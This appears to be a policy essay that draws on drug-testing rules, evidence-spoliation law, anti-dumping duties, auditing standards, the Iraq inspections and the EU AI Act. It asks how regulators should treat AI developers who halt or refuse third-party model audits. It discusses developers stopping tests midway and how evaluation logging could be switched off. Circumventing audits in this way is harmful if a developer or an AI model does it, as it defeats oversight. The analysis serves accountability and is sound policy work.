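FMCSA's *December 2025 Monthly Summary Report* (2025) shows that positive drug tests make up 82% of drivers' violations since January 2020. Refusals can make up at most 18%, and that share also includes alcohol violations. Most drivers with a violation therefore took the test and failed it. This fits a rule under which refusing gains them nothing, though the figures don't show how many would have refused under a milder one. At the start of 2026, the rules barred 202,345 drivers from driving commercially, and 159,226 of them hadn't begun the return-to-duty process.

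### Lost and withheld evidence in court

American judges distinguish between evidence that a party destroyed to keep it from an opponent and evidence that it merely lost. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) covers electronic information such as emails. As *Amended Rule 37(e)* (2017) explains, a judge may presume that lost information was unfavourable to the party that lost it only after finding that the party acted "with the intent to deprive another party of the information's ...". The judge needs the same finding to tell a jury to presume this or to decide the whole case against that party because of the loss.

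Federal appeals courts had disagreed about whether carelessness was enough to infer that lost evidence was unfavorable to the party that lost it, according to *Rule 37(e)* (2015). The committee that drafted the rule explained why it requires intent in a note quoted by the legal software company Logikcull: "Negligent or even grossly negligent behavior does not logically support that inference." People who destroy evidence to keep it from an opponent probably believe it would hurt them, while people who lose it by accident may not know what it contained. Similarly, a halt is weak evidence about a model if the developer had no idea how the audit was going.

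Judges seldom get a confession of intent, so they infer it from the circumstances. *Amended Rule 37(e)* describes a case in which the court found intent after a man with long experience in computing deleted a large amount of information and had no credible explanation. In another case, a company had destroyed documents under its routine retention policy, and the court found no bad faith. A regulator could look at the circumstances of a halt in the same way. A shutdown during an audit looks much less suspicious if it was triggered by a security alarm that automatically stops every outside job than if an executive ordered it by hand.

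A judge can still repair the damage without proof of intent, but only with measures "no greater than necessary" for that purpose. One court stopped a party from offering testimony about what a missing stretch of video had shown. An AI regulator could similarly stop a developer that halted an audit, even by accident, from advertising its own safety tests until it had completed a rerun.

Some American courts do not require intent. The rules on *Depositions And Discovery* in Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears many disputes between large companies, also allow the presumption against a party that recklessly lost electronic evidence.

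A halted audit is usually closer to withholding evidence than to destroying it, because the developer still has the model. If a party disobeys a court order to produce evidence, another part of Rule 37 lets the judge treat the disputed facts as proved. The Supreme Court limited such penalties in 1958, in a case brought by a Swiss holding company to recover property the US had seized during the Second World War. The company couldn't hand over certain bank records without breaking Swiss secrecy law, and it had made real efforts to get permission. The Court held that the trial judge shouldn't have dismissed the case for something the company couldn't help, but added that the judge might still draw inferences against the company on particular facts. This fits the argument that a developer under a genuine legal ban should be denied a certificate but not recorded as having failed.

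### The highest rate on file

Trade officials have one of the harshest rules on refusal. If a foreign company sells goods in the United States below their normal value, the Commerce Department can impose an anti-dumping duty on them. The department needs the company's price and cost records to calculate the duty, and because those records are abroad, it depends on the company to supply them.

The U.S. Code's *Determinations on basis of facts available* lets the Commerce Department fill gaps in a company's information in a dumping case with whatever other facts it has. The department may choose among those facts in a way that hurts the company only if it finds that the company didn't act "to the best of its ability". It may then apply the highest dumping rate from any stage of the case. It doesn't have to estimate what the rate would have been if the company had cooperated, or show that the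 rate reflects the company's "commercial reality".

A statement of the law's purpose, reproduced in a U.S. Court of International Trade document, justifies this as a deterrent, because a company shouldn't get a better result by refusing to cooperate than by cooperating fully. The department can therefore apply a rate without claiming that the missing records would have supported it.

An auditor could use the same two steps when a test stops partway. Suppose the run ends after 700 of the 1,000 prompts, with 12 unsafe replies. If a power failure stopped it, the auditor could provisionally assume that the remaining prompts would have produced unsafe replies at the same rate. That gives a total of about 17, which is within the limit of 20. If the developer stopped it without an excuse, the auditor could apply the highest rate from any comparable audit, say 4%, to the missing 300 prompts. That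 adds 12 unsafe replies, for a total of 24, and the model fails.

The rule is easy to overuse. The U.S. Commerce Department assigned an exporter called China Kingdom a duty rate of 223.01%, or $2.23 million on every $1 million of goods. The company had submitted some of its information after the deadline, and the department then declined to use any of the relevant information it had submitted. The U.S. Court of International Trade ruled that the department hadn't made the findings it needed before setting that information aside.

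International rules call for more caution. Under the World Trade Organization (WTO) anti-dumping agreement, a company that withholds information may get a worse result than if it had cooperated, but investigators should check the information they use instead against independent sources where they can. In 2001 a WTO panel found that the United States had misapplied the rule to three Japanese steelmakers. One of them, Kawasaki, hadn't supplied figures held by its American joint venture, which was among the companies asking for the anti-dumping duty. A developer could be in a similar position if it rented computers from a company that sold a competing model and those computers failed during the audit.

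### Accountants who can't get the evidence

Accountants are more reluctant to draw conclusions. International Standard on Auditing 705, which many countries have adopted, separates what an auditor has found from what an auditor couldn't find out:

| The auditor's position | What the auditor does |
|---|---|
| Has evidence of serious errors throughout the accounts | Gives an "adverse opinion", meaning that the accounts are wrong |
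| Lacks evidence on one important but limited matter | Approves the accounts except for that matter |
| Lacks evidence, and the gap could hide serious errors throughout | Disclaims any opinion, or resigns |

If managers restrict the audit, the auditor first asks them to lift the restriction and then takes the matter to the board. If neither step works and the gap in the evidence is wide enough, the auditor should resign where the law and the circumstances allow it, and otherwise disclaim an opinion. An auditor can't give an adverse opinion merely because managers refused access.

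An auditor's disclaimer of opinion is equivalent to withholding a certificate, and it works because companies need the certificate. The US Securities and Exchange Commission doesn't accept a disclaimer in place of an audit report, so a listed company that keeps blocking its auditor can eventually lose its stock-exchange listing. A disclaimer would do little to a developer that could sell its model without an audit.

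The distinction also lets readers of an adverse opinion know that an auditor found errors. For the same reason, a register of AI audits should record refusals separately from measured failures.

Investors may react strongly even when an auditor draws no conclusion. In October 2024 Ernst & Young resigned as auditor of Super Micro Computer, a maker of AI servers, saying it could no longer rely on what managers told it. The shares fell by about a third in a day. Four months later another firm, BDO, approved the same year's accounts, although it found serious weaknesses in the company's financial controls. Investors had good reason to worry, but the resignation was not proof that the accounts were false. Investors also reacted much more sharply than the diners and filmgoers who overlooked missing grades and reviews.

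A listed American company must announce its auditor's resignation within four business days. It must also describe any recent disagreements about the scope of the audit, and the auditor must state in a published letter whether it agrees with the company's account. METR had to negotiate for the right to disclose Anthropic's redactions. A law modelled on the accounting rules would give every AI auditor a similar right.

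### Iraq before 2003

Foreign governments took Iraq's obstruction of arms inspectors as evidence of hidden weapons, but they were wrong about the weapons. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare and give up its chemical and biological weapons, longer-range missiles and nuclear weapons programme. Iraqi officials delayed inspectors, hid documents and denied until 1995 that Iraq had ever produced biological weapons. The inspectors left in December 1998, and Iraq let them return only in November 2002, after the Security Council gave it a "final opportunity" to comply.

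Given that history, it was reasonable to suspect concealment. But suspicious governments could interpret almost anything as confirmation, even an inspection that found nothing, since Iraq might have hidden the weapons well. An American presidential commission concluded in 2005 that intelligence analysts had reasoned much like this, relying on Iraq's past deception and explaining away evidence that the weapons were gone.

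After the invasion of March 2003, the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team of more than a thousand people, searched Iraq for over a year. In its main report, from September 2004, the group said it had found no weapons stockpiles, only a small number of old chemical munitions. American troops later found several thousand more, all made before 1991. Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme and secretly destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991.

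The Survey Group attributed the obstruction to several motives. Saddam Hussein wanted the UN to lift its sanctions, but he wanted to keep the ability to make such weapons again. He feared Iran and wanted its leaders to think that he might still have them. His security services kept inspectors out of palaces and intelligence offices partly to protect him and partly because they suspected the inspectors of spying. Iraq also had trouble proving that the weapons were gone, because officials had destroyed many in secret and kept poor records.

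These motives are less certain than the absence of stockpiles. The Survey Group inferred them largely from interviews with Saddam and his captured officials, who had reasons to slant their accounts, and it found no written plan for rebuilding the arsenal.

Iraq's obstruction was weak evidence that it had weapons stockpiles, because a disarmed Iraq had nearly as many reasons to obstruct inspectors as an armed one. Most governments thought it was hiding stockpiles, but it was hiding something else. Similarly, a developer whose model is less capable than investors believe may block an audit to protect its share price, and the regulator would be wrong to conclude that the model is dangerous.

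UN inspectors in Iraq were also gathering direct evidence. Between November 2002 and March 2003, they carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites and found no stockpiles. In March, their chief, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that the remaining work would take months, but the invasion began less than two weeks later. An AI regulator with a halted audit, by contrast, can usually wait for a rerun.

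### The European Union's AI Act

The European Commission can now order evaluations of AI models and fine companies that refuse. Article 91 of the EU's AI Act lets it demand documents and information from providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Under Article 92, its AI Office can test the models itself or appoint independent experts to test them. That power applies from August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92*. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*.

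Article 101 allows a fine for refusing either demand, whether the refusal was intentional or negligent. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which for Alphabet would be more than €9 billion. Article 101 lists refusing access among the acts subject to the 3% maximum, although Lawfare puts the maximum for that act at 1%.

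The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. It entered into force on August 10, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The Commission can demand access to a model's weights, its source code and the computers it runs on, including everything the provider's own employees can use. Each demand must set a time limit, which the Commission can extend if the provider gives good reasons before the limit expires.

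The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging that would record the evaluation. If the provider complied, it would find it much harder to follow the prompts and replies, and therefore harder to stop the test based on how it was going. Without an enclave, though, the Commission would have to trust the provider to do this.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission has to send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The provider can see the documents that the findings mention, with other companies' secrets blacked out. The Commission normally has to impose the fine within five years of the refusal. Each step in its investigation restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time in court.

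The fine punishes the refusal without establishing anything about the model. The Commission can order a model off the market even before it opens proceedings, but only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the provider has broken the Act. A refusal might count as evidence of a breach, but the Commission would still have to show the urgent risk some other way, which may be difficult without testing the model. The procedure's one presumption against a company that stays silent concerns trade secrets. If the company doesn't answer a request to mark the confidential parts of its documents, the Commission may treat them as not confidential.

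A fine of 3% of turnover won't always deter a company from refusing an evaluation. A company with a turnover of €10 billion would pay at most €300 million, so if it expected a bad evaluation to cost it €1 billion, it would lose less by refusing. By early December 2026, four months after the Commission's powers took effect, it doesn't appear to have announced any fine for a refused evaluation, so it is too early to say how strictly it will use those powers.

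### Conditions for a strict rule

The drug-testing rules are among the strictest of these and among the easiest to defend. A urine test is cheap, usually takes well under an hour and reveals little about the person beyond drug use. Drivers and athletes accept the duty to take it before anyone asks them for a sample. Few people with nothing to hide have a reason to refuse, and the medical procedure covers most of those who do.

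A company answering an anti-dumping questionnaire must assemble detailed sales and cost records in a prescribed form by a deadline. It can easily fail without hiding anything, so a rule that presumes the worst will penalize honest companies more often. A strict presumption was also a poor fit for weapons inspections in Iraq in nearly every way. Inspectors needed access to military and security sites, which the regime had reasons to protect whether or not it had weapons, and Iraq couldn't prove its explanations even when they were true.

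An AI audit is currently more like the questionnaire than the urine test, because complying is burdensome. In the double-blind trials, lawyers and code reviewers did more work than the computers, and a developer has to let an outsider's code run next to its most valuable asset. Before adopting a strict rule, a regulator could reduce these burdens by publishing a standard test program that independent experts had already checked, so that developers didn't have to review new code for every audit. A protocol that revealed only the verdict would also put fewer of the developers' secrets at risk.

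The regulator would also need to define refusal as concretely as it is defined for drivers, so that both sides know in advance what counts. "Ending the auditor's access before the last prompt" and "not approving the test code within ten days after the neutral expert has cleared it" are clear enough, but "failing to cooperate" is too vague.

Someone other than the auditor should decide whether an excuse is good enough, just as the person who collects a driver's sample doesn't decide whether the driver refused. That person needs enough technical knowledge to examine a failed enclave or a disputed security alarm, and the developer needs a way to appeal. A developer with ten employees may have nobody to spare for a two-week code review, so a strict rule would put it at a disadvantage unless the regulator paid for the review or accepted the standard test.
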